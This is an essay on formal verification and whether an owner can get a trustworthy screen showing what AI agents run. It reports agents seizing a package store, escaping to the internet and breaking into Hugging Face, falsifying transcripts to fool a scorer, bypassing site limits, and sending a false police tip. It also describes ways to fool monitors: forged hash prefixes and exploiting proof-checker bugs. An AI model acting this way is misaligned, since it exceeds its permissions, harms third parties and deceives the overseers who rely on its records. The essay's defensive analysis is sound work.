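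These tools usually run on Linux. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four counting tools on a test version from June 2026. The source tree had about 43 million lines. About 32.4 million were code, and most of the rest were comments or blank lines. That is roughly 3,700 times as much code as the 8,700 lines of C in seL4. The largest driver, for AMD's graphics and AI chips, had 6.35 million lines. Nvidia publishes the source code of its kernel driver but not most of the software above it, so outsiders can prove little about the whole. Firefox and Chromium are similar in size to Linux, with tens of millions of lines each.

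Linux also changes constantly. It grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the test version that sk measured. Corbet (2025), in *Development statistics for the 6.15 kernel*, counted 14,612 changes by 2,068 developers in one development cycle of about nine weeks, or more than 200 changes a day. Small changes to seL4 took two or three days to verify. At two days each, the changes in one Linux cycle would need about 29,000 days of proof work. That is only about 14 days per developer, but the estimate assumes that somebody has already proved Linux correct and that a typical change to Linux would require no more proof work than a small change to seL4 did.

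Raw line counts exaggerate the problem. Most of the kernel's growth comes from drivers, many of them for hardware that the owner doesn't have. Linux loads many drivers only when the matching device is present. Part of AMD's driver is machine-generated lists of hardware settings. But if the owner's machine used only 5 per cent of the code, that would still be 1.6 million lines, nearly 190 times as many as in seL4.

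A better reply is that the owner can confine large software without proving it correct, as Boeing's engineers did with the Linux camera system on their helicopter. The screen could then truthfully show that a particular copy of Linux was running in the AI's compartment. The owner could not rely on it to show which Python script was running inside that Linux, because that information would have to come from the unproved kernel. So the first premise is true for the question Roger asked, but much weaker for an owner who accepts a less detailed answer.

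### Flaws in Linux

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue lists publicly known security flaws by number. After the Linux kernel team assigned its 10,000th CVE number, senior Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman published the team's totals, sorted by the year each flaw was fixed.

| Year of the fix | CVE numbers for the Linux kernel |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,041 |
| 2023 | 1,464 |
| 2024 | 3,069 |
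| 2025 | 2,421, with 73 more reserved |

The pace then increased sharply. TechSpot (2026) reports an average of about 500 flaws per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from version 7.0, and more than 1,500 in version 7.2. With a release about every nine weeks, 1,500 flaws is about 24 a day. AI tools found most of the recent flaws.

These numbers include many flaws that hardly matter. LWN's *Kroah-Hartman* notes that Linux became the largest issuer of CVE numbers in 2025, but this is partly because the kernel team gives a number to almost any bug fix that might affect security. In 2024, heise online's *Linux* reported complaints, some from kernel developers, that many of the numbers were not for real vulnerabilities. The team had withdrawn only about a hundred of some 3,375. A Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release* (2026) says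 most of the newer flaws are low priority and many are in old or obscure drivers.

These objections make the counts less alarming but don't refute the premise, because an AI needs only one flaw that helps it falsify what the owner's screen shows. If only one in a hundred of the flaws fixed in 2025 could have helped, that would still be 24 flaws.

The counts also cover only flaws that developers have already repaired. The owner cares about how many remain, which nobody can count directly. The recent jump suggests that there are many. The number of flaws found per release roughly tripled while the code grew by only a few per cent, so most of the newly found flaws must have been there before anyone looked with AI. In principle, the same tools could eventually help eliminate the remaining flaws, but developers would have to remove flaws faster than they add them, in a kernel that can gain half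 a million lines in one cycle.

### What AI systems have found and used

The 2026 funding call from Dalrymple's programme at ARIA cites several results that Anthropic published in March and April of that year. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated 14 of them high severity. Claude Mythos Preview found the old flaw in OpenBSD, which let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it just by connecting. It also found several flaws in the Linux kernel that let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine.

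The Linux results matter most for the screen, because these flaws would have turned an AI with an ordinary user's rights into an administrator.

In July 2026, AI agents used such flaws without anyone asking them to attack those systems. According to OpenAI's report, its agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, the package store in their test environment. On 19 July, agents also took full control of one of OpenAI's own machines through a Linux kernel flaw that had recently been published but not yet fixed on that machine. An owner who relies on repairs therefore has to install them before the AI can exploit the flaws, which is difficult with 24 new CVE numbers a day.

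The third premise therefore looks secure. Supporters of formal verification accept it but draw a different conclusion. The ARIA call argues that software gives defenders the advantage because code has a limited range of possible behaviours. If a proof shows that the code stays within its specification, no attacker, however capable, has anything left to find. The call limits this claim to attacks that work purely by sending data to running code, which excludes wrongly configured systems, tampering with suppliers, physical leaks and the deception of people.

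Those exclusions mattered in July. OpenAI had given its agents a shared password for the package store, and the agents first used the password to leave one another messages. They did not exploit any flaw, so a proof that the store's code met its specification would not have prevented this.

### How long it took OpenAI to notice

Because a sound checker has to refuse whatever it cannot prove harmless, the fourth premise leaves an owner with unproved software two options. In practice, most operators accept the risk but try to reduce it by watching for trouble and stepping in. How well this works depends on how soon they notice, and OpenAI's report gives the dates:

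- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a security test in which agents are using the package store as a message board, and decide that the test need not stop.
- **5 July:** After the store crashes, a second alert leads staff to discover that someone has taken administrator control of it. Agents have had this control since 26 June. OpenAI takes the store offline and blocks the route they used.
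- **7 and 8 July:** Tests resume, and the next day agents reach the internet through a different flaw.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in.
- **19 and 20 July:** A third alert, about other activity on OpenAI's own systems, starts an investigation. The next day OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in.

OpenAI thus took nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face noticed the attack first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring raised the alarm, and AI agents then helped reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events.

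OpenAI also lacked a fully reliable record of what its agents had run. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, describes how about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR found that some agents had learned to make their transcripts show one command while the machine ran another. Roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. The agents were trying to mislead an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read the transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, but a person reading the transcripts would also have seen the wrong commands.

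This is close to the case that Roger described, and the display guarantee would have helped. A list that the agents could not alter, showing what each machine was running, would have contradicted the false transcripts. It would also have helped when an agent put its own software into the package store under the name of a trusted program, though OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. A screen showing only names would not have revealed the substitution, but one showing hashes would have.

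For the rest of the incident, the screen would have been less useful. While agents controlled the package store, they ran their own scripts inside it, so a list of processes would have shown only the store, just as it shows only the interpreter when Python runs a script. During the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's screens would mostly have shown agents using tools they were allowed to use. Hugging Face could have learned more from such a screen, because agents ran code on 41 of its servers.

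The decision on 27 June is harder to blame on missing information. The staff who handled the first alert already knew that the agents had improvised a message board, and an internal team had noticed similar activity a month earlier. OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its importance at the time, and a truthful screen would not have changed that.

### Ten weeks until Anthropic found a false police tip

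Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI's incident became public. In its first disclosure, Anthropic says it started the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. The earliest incidents it found dated from April.

After a further disclosure in September, an October report covered less serious cases, some on US government websites. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes models that submitted real forms, used a flaw to run commands on a university's server, and obtained public data without paying the fee. Most of these cases began when Claude met a restriction or an error and worked around it instead of stopping. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that the company describes the real-world impact as minimal.

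On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic found the submission 72 days later, on 28 September. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective followed it up.

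The display guarantee would not have helped Anthropic here. The machine was running the program Anthropic expected, with a web tool Claude was allowed to use, so a truthful screen would have looked the same before and after the tip. Anthropic also already had the information in its transcripts, and reading them is how it discovered these events, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. But for ten weeks, no human or machine had looked at the right transcript. The university might have benefited from a truthful screen, because commands it had not authorised were running on its server.

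Both companies responded by refusing whole classes of action. OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing network access from the affected research environment, and Anthropic ended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This supports the fourth premise, because neither company could tell in advance which connections were harmless. But both have also sought less drastic measures. Anthropic replaced some tests with offline versions and built tools to detect and block similar behaviour. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products, which were not active in these tests, would have classified the attack as unsafe. Such measures lower the risk the owner accepts, but they don't guarantee which program is running.

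### Objections that come from the physical world

A proof also doesn't remove all the risk. In a long 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the landing software for internal bugs, but the check did not cover the landing itself, or even a short circuit in the rover's computer. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk in place.

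Dickson mostly criticized plans to prove that a drone or a DNA synthesis machine will do no harm. Some of his objections have little force against a screen on a computer. He pointed out that biology has no complete set of rules, but a processor's manual comes fairly close to one. He also doubted that anyone could collect accurate enough data about the starting state of a physical system, but a computer's owner can restart it and measure the software it loads.

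Other objections do apply. The proof is about a model of the chip, and Rowhammer and faulty processor cores show that real chips sometimes behave differently. Dickson also argued that a guarantee with a known failure rate is of little interest against an adversary. A machine that makes a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is not safe, because someone can keep trying. An AI trying to falsify the screen could likewise search for the 1 per cent of actions that the checker gets wrong.

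Dickson wrote that if proofs of safety for physical devices were practical, they would be so valuable that examples should already exist. That argument applies here in part. Software has examples, including seL4, but 17 years after its proof nobody has used it to guarantee the screen of a general-purpose computer. This is some evidence that the task is hard, but it could also mean that few people needed such a screen before they had AI agents to watch.

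Omohundro, whose proposals Dickson was criticising, answered that engineers should first specify the class of attackers they are defending against. Proofs about the software are enough against an attacker who can reach a machine only through its digital inputs, while physical attacks require models of the device. This answer suits the display guarantee, because an AI without a robot or a human helper can reach the machine only through those inputs. Rowhammer is the exception, because a program can cause it from inside the machine.

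He also thought that critics had misread the DNA example. Under the proposal, a safety board would list the permitted sequences and the machine would have to prove only that it made nothing else; nobody was proposing to work out automatically which sequences are safe for humans. An owner could likewise permit only programs on a list. The screen would then be much easier to keep accurate, but the AI could no longer write and run a new program every minute, which may be the work the owner wanted.

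### What a replacement would cost

Hatfield-Dodds, who made the bet about the lock, gave three reasons in *Formal Verification is Overrated* for doubting that proofs can make AI safe. First, even a small AI model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verification tools. Tools that treat the weights as exact real numbers don't help, because computers round them. Second, after proving something about a model of the world, someone still has to show that the model is accurate. Third, explicitly written software will not outperform machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks.

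The display guarantee avoids the first problem because it makes no claim about the weights. The second problem still applies on a smaller scale, because the chip may not match its model. The third is less serious than it is for plans to replace neural networks, because the owner can keep the network and replace only the software around it. But the replacement software also has to compete, and the cost can be roughly estimated.

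Suppose developers rewrote Linux as 3,700 separate parts, each the size of seL4. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar new kernel would take 6 person-years, so the proofs for all the parts would take about 22,000 person-years and cost $4.4 billion at $200,000 per person-year. Rewriting Linux would cost another $1.47 billion, according to one of the tools that sk used. The total of about $5.9 billion is not far above Roger's budget, which was the roughly $5 billion cost of building the Large Hadron Collider.

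This estimate is very optimistic, because it assumes that the parts never affect one another. Heiser's rule is that the work grows with the square of the specification's size. If the parts could not be separated, and the specification grew in proportion to the code, the proof would take more than 80 million person-years. The amount of work therefore depends mainly on how cleanly engineers can divide the software. Neither figure accounts for the browser, most of the software for AI chips, or any loss of speed.

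The researcher who later reviewed Dalrymple's plan agreed with Roger's objection and doubted that developers would pay for such safety even if the technical parts worked. The reviewer's test case was a robot factory, which seemed to be about the least that a useful AI should be able to run, and the reviewer thought nobody could prove it safe under the plan. One of the two people who wrote the 2023 explanation of the plan still admired it when he returned to it later, but his main concern was that nobody had built even a simple prototype after two years. He suggested falling back on ordinary software engineering without formal proofs.

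Omohundro uses essentially the second and third premises of this argument as reasons to start verifying. In a reply to Hatfield-Dodds, posted under a published response to critics of "guaranteed safe" AI, he wrote that a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe, and that powerful AI will find and exploit its weaknesses. For large neural networks, he relies on a gatekeeper that checks a proof of each output, as in proof-carrying code.

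On software, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for other safety work. Omohundro makes a strong case that proofs are necessary against a capable enough attacker. But proofs can be necessary and still be too burdensome, and his argument gives developers no reason to expect that their rivals will take on the same burden.

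The ARIA call suggests that society would gain from paying. It estimates that a robust defence against purely digital attacks would be worth at least a trillion pounds a year worldwide, far more than the optimistic estimate for Linux. A single developer would receive only a small share of that benefit, while rivals could go on using ordinary Linux with the latest drivers. Developers do make some sacrifices after an incident. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage. But giving up one unreleased model is a much smaller sacrifice than working for years on software that lags behind everyone else's.

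ARIA's funding is far below what a replacement for Linux would need. The call offers £20 million, most of it for three to six small teams that will each build and prove one security-critical component at a time. They will work in eight-week cycles, and in one week of each cycle an independent team will try to break what they have built, which is at least the kind of early test the reviewers asked for. The call also relies on AI to do much of the proving, and if that makes proofs cheap enough, the fifth premise will probably be the first to fail.

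## What AI-written proofs change

The cost estimates for replacing Linux assumed that people write the proofs. Roger's 2023 guess that no competitive method was on the horizon seems to have assumed this too. Since then, AI systems have learned to write proofs, first for functions of a few dozen lines and, by autumn 2026, for a whole small operating system.

### Why the author of a proof doesn't matter

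A proof is hard to find but can be checked mechanically. The proof that the eBPF extension's two records always fit had 33 steps. If ten rules could apply at each step, a blind search would face 10<sup>33</sup> possible sequences, while a checker would examine only 33 steps. Tegmark said in a November 2025 talk that 300 lines of Python are enough for the check.

The owner can therefore accept a proof from an AI that they don't trust at all. A dishonest AI might persuade a human reviewer that a false claim is true, but a correct checker would reject its argument. Dalrymple's plan relied on this when it let other AIs help with the search.

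A checker can't verify that the theorem is the one the owner wanted. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), an account of a large mathematical collaboration, warns that Lean does not protect against wrong statements, whether people or AI tools write them. Some AI tools edit the statements and definitions in a file as well as the proofs, so the owner has to keep the specification where the AI cannot change it.

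### Programs of up to a hundred lines

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) presents 12,504 specifications for testing vericoding, in which an AI model writes a program together with a proof that it meets a given specification. One task was to write a program that adds two binary numbers stored as lists of digits. The model received the specification with gaps for the code and the proof. If the checker rejected an answer, the model received the error messages and could try again, usually for up to five attempts in total. A separate script checked for cheating, such as a command that makes the checker skip a proof.

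| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust with the verifier Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the figures in the middle column, which no single model achieved. Dafny was easiest because automatic solvers fill in many of the steps. Bursuc and colleagues think Lean was hardest mostly because the models had been trained on mathematics rather than on programs.

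On an older test, in which models only have to prove existing code correct, the reported success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year. The first figure is for one model in 2024, and the second is for several models combined in 2025. The best single model in 2025 reached 89 per cent, which is still a large improvement.

Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines, and the success rate fell as solutions got longer. The function `clip` would easily fit within that length, but a kernel would not.

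Scores have risen since. On CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks, the nine models of 2025 together solved 8.1 per cent. *VeriBench* (2026) cites a finding that Claude Code now solves nearly all of CLEVER when it can use the compiler's feedback. The conditions differed, so not all of the rise is due to better models. A hobbyist added tasks in SPARK, a language for high-reliability software, and reports in *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* that a fairly small model on a desktop computer solved 25 of 26. Models still fail many harder problems. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets 77 classical algorithms with the same requirements in all three languages, and Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3 per cent in Dafny.

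### Compression and messaging

zlib is a compression library found in almost every computer. In 2026 a general-purpose AI translated it from C into Lean and proved the translation correct, as Lean's creator de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean*. The main theorem is:

for all data under 1 gigabyte and every compression level, decompress(compress(data, level)) = data.

This rules out any loss or corruption when data is compressed and then decompressed. On its own it is a weak specification, because a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would satisfy it if the decompressor did the same. It also doesn't cover files that the compressor did not produce, and an attacker would send such files. However, the port passed zlib's test suite, and other proofs cover some of its parts.

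kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the port. The blogger removed the proofs, so that a Claude agent would not give up early, and let the agent test the code over a weekend. In more than 105 million runs it found no memory errors in the Lean code. It did find two flaws that the proofs did not cover. The part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified, crashed on a 156-byte file that claimed to hold several exabytes.

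The second flaw was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. If *n* was the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wrapped around to 23, and the program tried to read an enormous amount of data into 23 bytes. This is the same kind of mistake as the kernel's 64-letter slot, but it was in the trusted computing base of a proved program.

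Most computers still run the C version of zlib. The change list on zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* describes one flaw that could cause the program to write up to 8 megabytes past the end of a 32-kilobyte buffer, and another that Claude Opus 5.5 found.

Signal, a messaging app with more than 100 million users, is a more ambitious target. In October 2025, Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* described proofs that Signal's engineers re-run whenever they change the code. The proofs covered only the core of one new component, and the company considered verification of the full codebase "still some distance away". According to de Moura, a larger project, Signal Shot, was announced on 21 April 2026. Signal, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, want to verify the protocol and its Rust implementation.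 Tegmark's slides give the first stage as verifying abstract models of the protocols, before any code. In June, Lean FRO (2026) still called the project a "moonshot". Success would protect messages in transit, but the phone's operating system would still control what its owner sees.

### A Unix kernel proved by agents

The result closest to Roger's request is a correctness proof for the kernel of xv6, a small Unix-like operating system that MIT wrote for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich directed Claude Code agents that completed the proof in 102 days (*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, 2026). The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. It was not designed for proof, but it needed few changes apart from repairs.

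The proof covers much that seL4's proofs assume or leave out, including several processor cores running at once, the start-up code, and a disk that writes directly to memory. It starts from the official mathematical model of RISC-V processors and applies to the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

The main theorem is about a text console. If the user types "echo hello world", the machine can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This holds no matter how the cores interleave their work or when the power fails. The theorem covers everything from the user's programs to the text that appears, including the kernel and the console driver, which had no proof on the owner's seL4 machine.

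The theorem still falls short of the display guarantee, because the only programs it covers are seven small commands such as echo and grep. If a user runs an unverified program in a sandbox, the theorem still guarantees that the kernel and, with minor exceptions, the files are protected. But the program can still print a fake prompt on the console, so the theorem guarantees nothing about the console's text until the next restart. An AI's programs would be among these unverified programs.

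The original xv6 had a simple version of Roger's screen. Pressing Control-P printed a list of running processes. The feature read the list without locking it, so that it would still work when a student's mistake had frozen the kernel. Kaashoek and Zeldovich removed the feature from the verified version.

The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6. One was that xv6 did not clear the processor's cache of recently used instructions after loading a new program, so the processor could execute leftover instructions from an earlier process. A screen could then have shown the correct hash of the new program while the processor was executing those old instructions.

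The agents needed a lot of guidance. The two researchers typed 6,058 prompts, which together were about three times as long as their paper. Agents were good at completing a proof once the specification was clear but bad at inventing the concepts that keep proofs manageable. Several kept producing lemmas for days without getting closer to the goal. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the formal methods company Galois, describes a similar division of labour, with a person as "project manager".

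### Cost per line

A rough comparison with seL4 is possible at $200,000 per person-year, if both MIT researchers worked full time for the whole 102 days.

| Proof | Lines of kernel code | Person-years | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, original proof | 7,500 | 20.5 | $550 |
| A second kernel like seL4, as Klein and colleagues estimated | 7,500 | 6 | $160 |
| xv6, with AI agents | 6,657 | 0.56 | $17 |

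The last figure includes the AI subscriptions, which cost less than $3,000 (under 50 cents a line), but not the rented computers. The middle row is the fairer comparison because it leaves out the work on general tools, and the xv6 proof used existing tools. By that measure, AI made the proof about nine times cheaper. The xv6 proof covers more of the hardware than seL4's, but it doesn't show that one process cannot read another's secrets, which seL4's confidentiality theorem does show.

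Lean FRO reports a smaller gain for the Move programming language's borrow checker, a tool that checks how programs use memory. Verifying it with AI took 27 working days, against an estimate of five to six months.

At $17 a line, proofs for the 32.4 million lines of Linux would cost about $550 million, compared with the earlier estimate of $4.4 billion. Both estimates assume that engineers can divide Linux into parts that never affect one another. If Linux can't be divided this way, the agents' weakness at inventing concepts would matter more.

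### Omohundro's forecast

In a 2024 reply to Dickson's critique, Omohundro wrote that several experts expected AI to reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026. He believed this would "open the floodgates" for safety applications. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* notes that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at a mathematics olympiad for school students in 2024.

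The forecast about mathematics was right and, if anything, too cautious. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said in June that AI was finishing almost every task in one of his projects within hours. Just weeks earlier, he said, such tasks had taken skilled volunteers weeks. A mathematician quoted in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* had considered one large formalisation "a fantasy" in 2025 but changed their mind in June 2026. Lean FRO's timeline for September lists a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic announced, and a new result on gaps between prime numbers that GPT-6 Astra helped to establish. OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, also came with a machine-checked proof.

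AI-written proofs have only partly spread from mathematics to software. The xv6 proof shows that AI can also write proofs about programs, but the version of zlib that people use has no such proof, and Signal's is unfinished. In mathematics, the statement to prove often already exists, and a proved theorem stays proved. A proof about software is useful only if someone has written the right specification and replaced the old program with the proved one, and the proof must be updated when the program changes.

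### Proved, and still misleading

Suppose the owner specifies that the screen must show the first eight characters of each running program's hash and nothing else. An AI writes the display program and a proof that it meets this specification, and the checker correctly accepts the proof.

Each character has 16 possible values, so there are 16<sup>8</sup>, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. An AI can disguise a program that copies private files by adding a meaningless comment, computing the hash, and repeating this with other comments until the first eight characters match those of total.py's hash. At ten million attempts a second, this takes about seven minutes on average. The screen then shows what the specification requires, and the owner believes that total.py is running.

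Showing all 64 characters would stop this attack only if the owner compares all of them. If the specification describes only the text sent to the screen, the display program could still draw that text in the same colour as the background.

Real specifications have had similar errors. *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an inequality that AlphaProof proved very quickly. The Lean version contained *n*<sup>3/2</sup>, but Lean treated 3/2 as whole-number division and discarded the remainder, so the exponent became 1 and the theorem was about *n*. Tao thought the likely cause was that he had not reviewed an AI's translation carefully enough.

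Having the AI review its own statements doesn't reliably help. *AI4SLT* (2026), on a Lean library for statistics, reports three wrong statements that survived several rounds of AI review. People found them by constructing counterexamples. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited 161 Lean tasks and found flaws in 81 of the reference specifications. In two cases, Claude had proved its own specification equivalent to the reference, but no program could satisfy either one. In a sample of successful answers from the vericoding benchmark, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations.

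*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes security software that AI agents wrote and proved in SPARK. The verifier confirmed all 49,280 conditions it had to check, but some defects remained. One encoder worked for only one set of parameters, and a routine for deriving keys had two things in the wrong order. Nobody had specified the properties that would have revealed these mistakes.

A similar error got into the xv6 project. For a time, its theorem about surviving a power failure assumed that the disk returned to its factory contents at every restart, so the theorem was true but useless. An agent had recorded the assumption in one bullet point of a long design document. The researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

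A person who wants to know what the final xv6 theorem means has to understand 4,627 lines of definitions and the 21,212-line processor model. That is far less than the 1.6 million lines of the whole proof, but the definitions alone are more than two-thirds as long as the kernel.

### Hardware models and upkeep

A proof about software also needs a correct model of the machine. Kaashoek and Zeldovich compared their model with an emulator, a real RISC-V board and a simulated processor design, and found 35 differences in 77 tests. Many were harmless, but the model assumed that the disk handles requests in order, and the emulator's disk did not, so they had to correct the model and the affected proofs. They also found an error in the official processor model, which allowed one core to restore a memory mapping that another had just deleted. AI can speed up such tests, but they cover only the cases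 someone tries. Many chip makers also publish too little about their designs for outsiders to build such a model.

Keeping proofs up to date now takes much less time. Any change to xv6's source moves instructions around in the finished kernel and breaks many proofs at once. The agents repaired the proofs after 26 such updates. Of the 25 repairs that the researchers could time, half took 35 minutes or less, the average was about 95 minutes, and the longest took 12 hours. Small changes to seL4 took people two or three days.

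At that average, the 14,612 changes in one nine-week Linux cycle would keep about 15 agents busy around the clock. This estimate assumes that a change to Linux is no harder to handle than one to a kernel nearly 5,000 times smaller, which is unlikely. Proofs can also break when the proof language changes. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), new versions of Lean used to break older definitions and theorems, so people constantly had to repair the libraries.

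### False proofs that a checker accepts

If a logic is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then every safety property it proves is true of the model. Kang and Kim give this argument. Suppose the logic proves that a program never does something bad, but on some input the program does it after a million steps. Following those million steps is a finite calculation, and the logic can prove its result. The logic would then prove both that the program is safe and that it isn't, so it would be inconsistent.

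In practice, the weak point has been the software that applies the logic. A bug in a proof checker can let someone prove a contradiction, and from a contradiction any statement follows, including the display guarantee. People and AI systems found several such bugs in Lean in 2026:

- **22 July:** Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) fixed a bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running hostile code in the same process as the checker.
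- **25 July:** Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. According to Openwall (2026), both Lean's checker and nanoda, an independent one, accepted it.
- **28 July:** Kiran Gopinathan traced the false proof to a bug in Lean's checker. The developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to the account quoted by skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.
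- **14 September:** Lean FRO's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) fixed three more routes to a contradiction, all found with OpenAI's internal models.

One of the September bugs came from a shortcut. The checker often has to test whether two expressions are equal, and the test can miss some equalities. To save time, the checker grouped expressions that had passed. If it had found A equal to B and B equal to C, it treated A and C as equal even when a direct test would have failed. Its results therefore depended on the order of earlier tests, and a specially built file could use this to derive a contradiction. The new version records each pair separately.

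Another bug was in a 32-bit counter that recorded how many parts of the program were using a piece of memory. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could make the counter wrap around, so that the checker released memory it was still using.

A second checker helps less than one might expect. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that nanoda did not share the bug behind the false Collatz proof, which also exploited a separate bug in nanoda. Two programmers rarely make the same mistake by accident, but an attacker who can test against both checkers needs only one file that exploits a flaw in each.

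Some settings also make the trusted computing base much larger. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean command that lets compiled code calculate part of a proof, so users must trust the whole compiler. It recommends a tool called comparator, which forbids such commands. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits exploited a function that cuts up text and got Lean to display a bogus proof as checked. The firm stresses that this was not a bug in the core checker.

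*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) concludes from the summer's bugs that machine-checked proof only moves the need for trust to the checker, its compiler and the operating system. This is true, and Thompson made much the same point about compilers. But the September bugs required deliberately constructed input, so they cast little doubt on proofs by honest authors. They matter for the owner's machine because the AI writing the proofs might be looking for such bugs. De Moura expects more of these bugs because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

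As with a flawed action checker, an AI might learn to do this without anyone intending it, because developers reward models in training when Lean accepts their proofs. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes a small bet between its authors on whether this will happen. The author who expects it to happen argues that this kind of training consistently produces models that cheat.

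One remedy is to prove the checker correct, as Cai and colleagues did with Keel for eBPF extensions. CakeML's methods can extend such a proof down to the machine code. For Lean, the Lean FRO plans more testing and more independent checkers. Lean 4.34.0 added checks that should catch some malformed definitions even if another part of the checker fails.

AI agents can build verified checkers too. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mainly on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote checkers for the answers of several automatic solvers, using about 45,000 lines of the proof language Isabelle and 87,000 lines of Rust. The agents' own tests passed each time, but some of the work was wrong. One component allowed a false proof, and another's tests missed three planted errors. A third passed verification, but the code that printed its result could print the wrong verdict. Independent reviews and tests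 that the agents could not influence found these flaws.

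## Smaller guarantees that may be reachable

An owner who can't get the full display guarantee on an ordinary computer may still be able to get part of it. The goals below are listed roughly from easiest to hardest. Companies already run services that come close to meeting the easiest, and the hardest is still a research target.

### A server that reports its code and its model

Many AI servers have a single job: they load a model, answer requests and run nothing else. Someone who uses such a server from a phone could ask for this:

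for every report that the phone accepts, the server that signed it started with code whose hash is *c* and model weights whose hash is *w*, and both hashes are on a public list.

Apple has run a service of this kind since 2024. Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, on servers with Apple's own chips. It works roughly as follows:

1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in a public log that allows additions but no deletions.
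2. The phone receives signed reports from several servers, each with the server's measurements and its public encryption key.
3. The phone rejects any server whose measurements are not in the log.
4. The phone encrypts the request so that only the remaining servers can read it.

The log stops Apple from secretly running special software for one user, because the phone would reject any software missing from the log, and anyone can inspect the software in it.

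A start-up report is more informative on these servers than on a PC, because much less can change afterwards. Administrators can't log in remotely. The servers run only code that Apple has signed in advance, and they don't allow just-in-time compilation. The report therefore stays accurate until the server restarts, unless someone exploits a flaw in the running software.

Model weights can take up hundreds of gigabytes, so hashing the whole file at every start would be slow. Servers can use a hash tree instead. For a 400-gigabyte file, the server divides the data into about 98 million blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. It packs these hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, then hashes the new blocks and repeats the process. After four rounds of packing, one block is left, and its hash identifies the entire file. When the server reads a block of the weights, it can check that block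 with only five hashes, and the check fails if the block has been altered.

Users still have to trust Apple for nearly everything else. Apple makes the servers' chips and software, and the phone that checks the reports. It has published source code for only some components, but it releases the compiled software for each version, lets researchers run it on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious flaws. No machine-checked proof covers the whole system.

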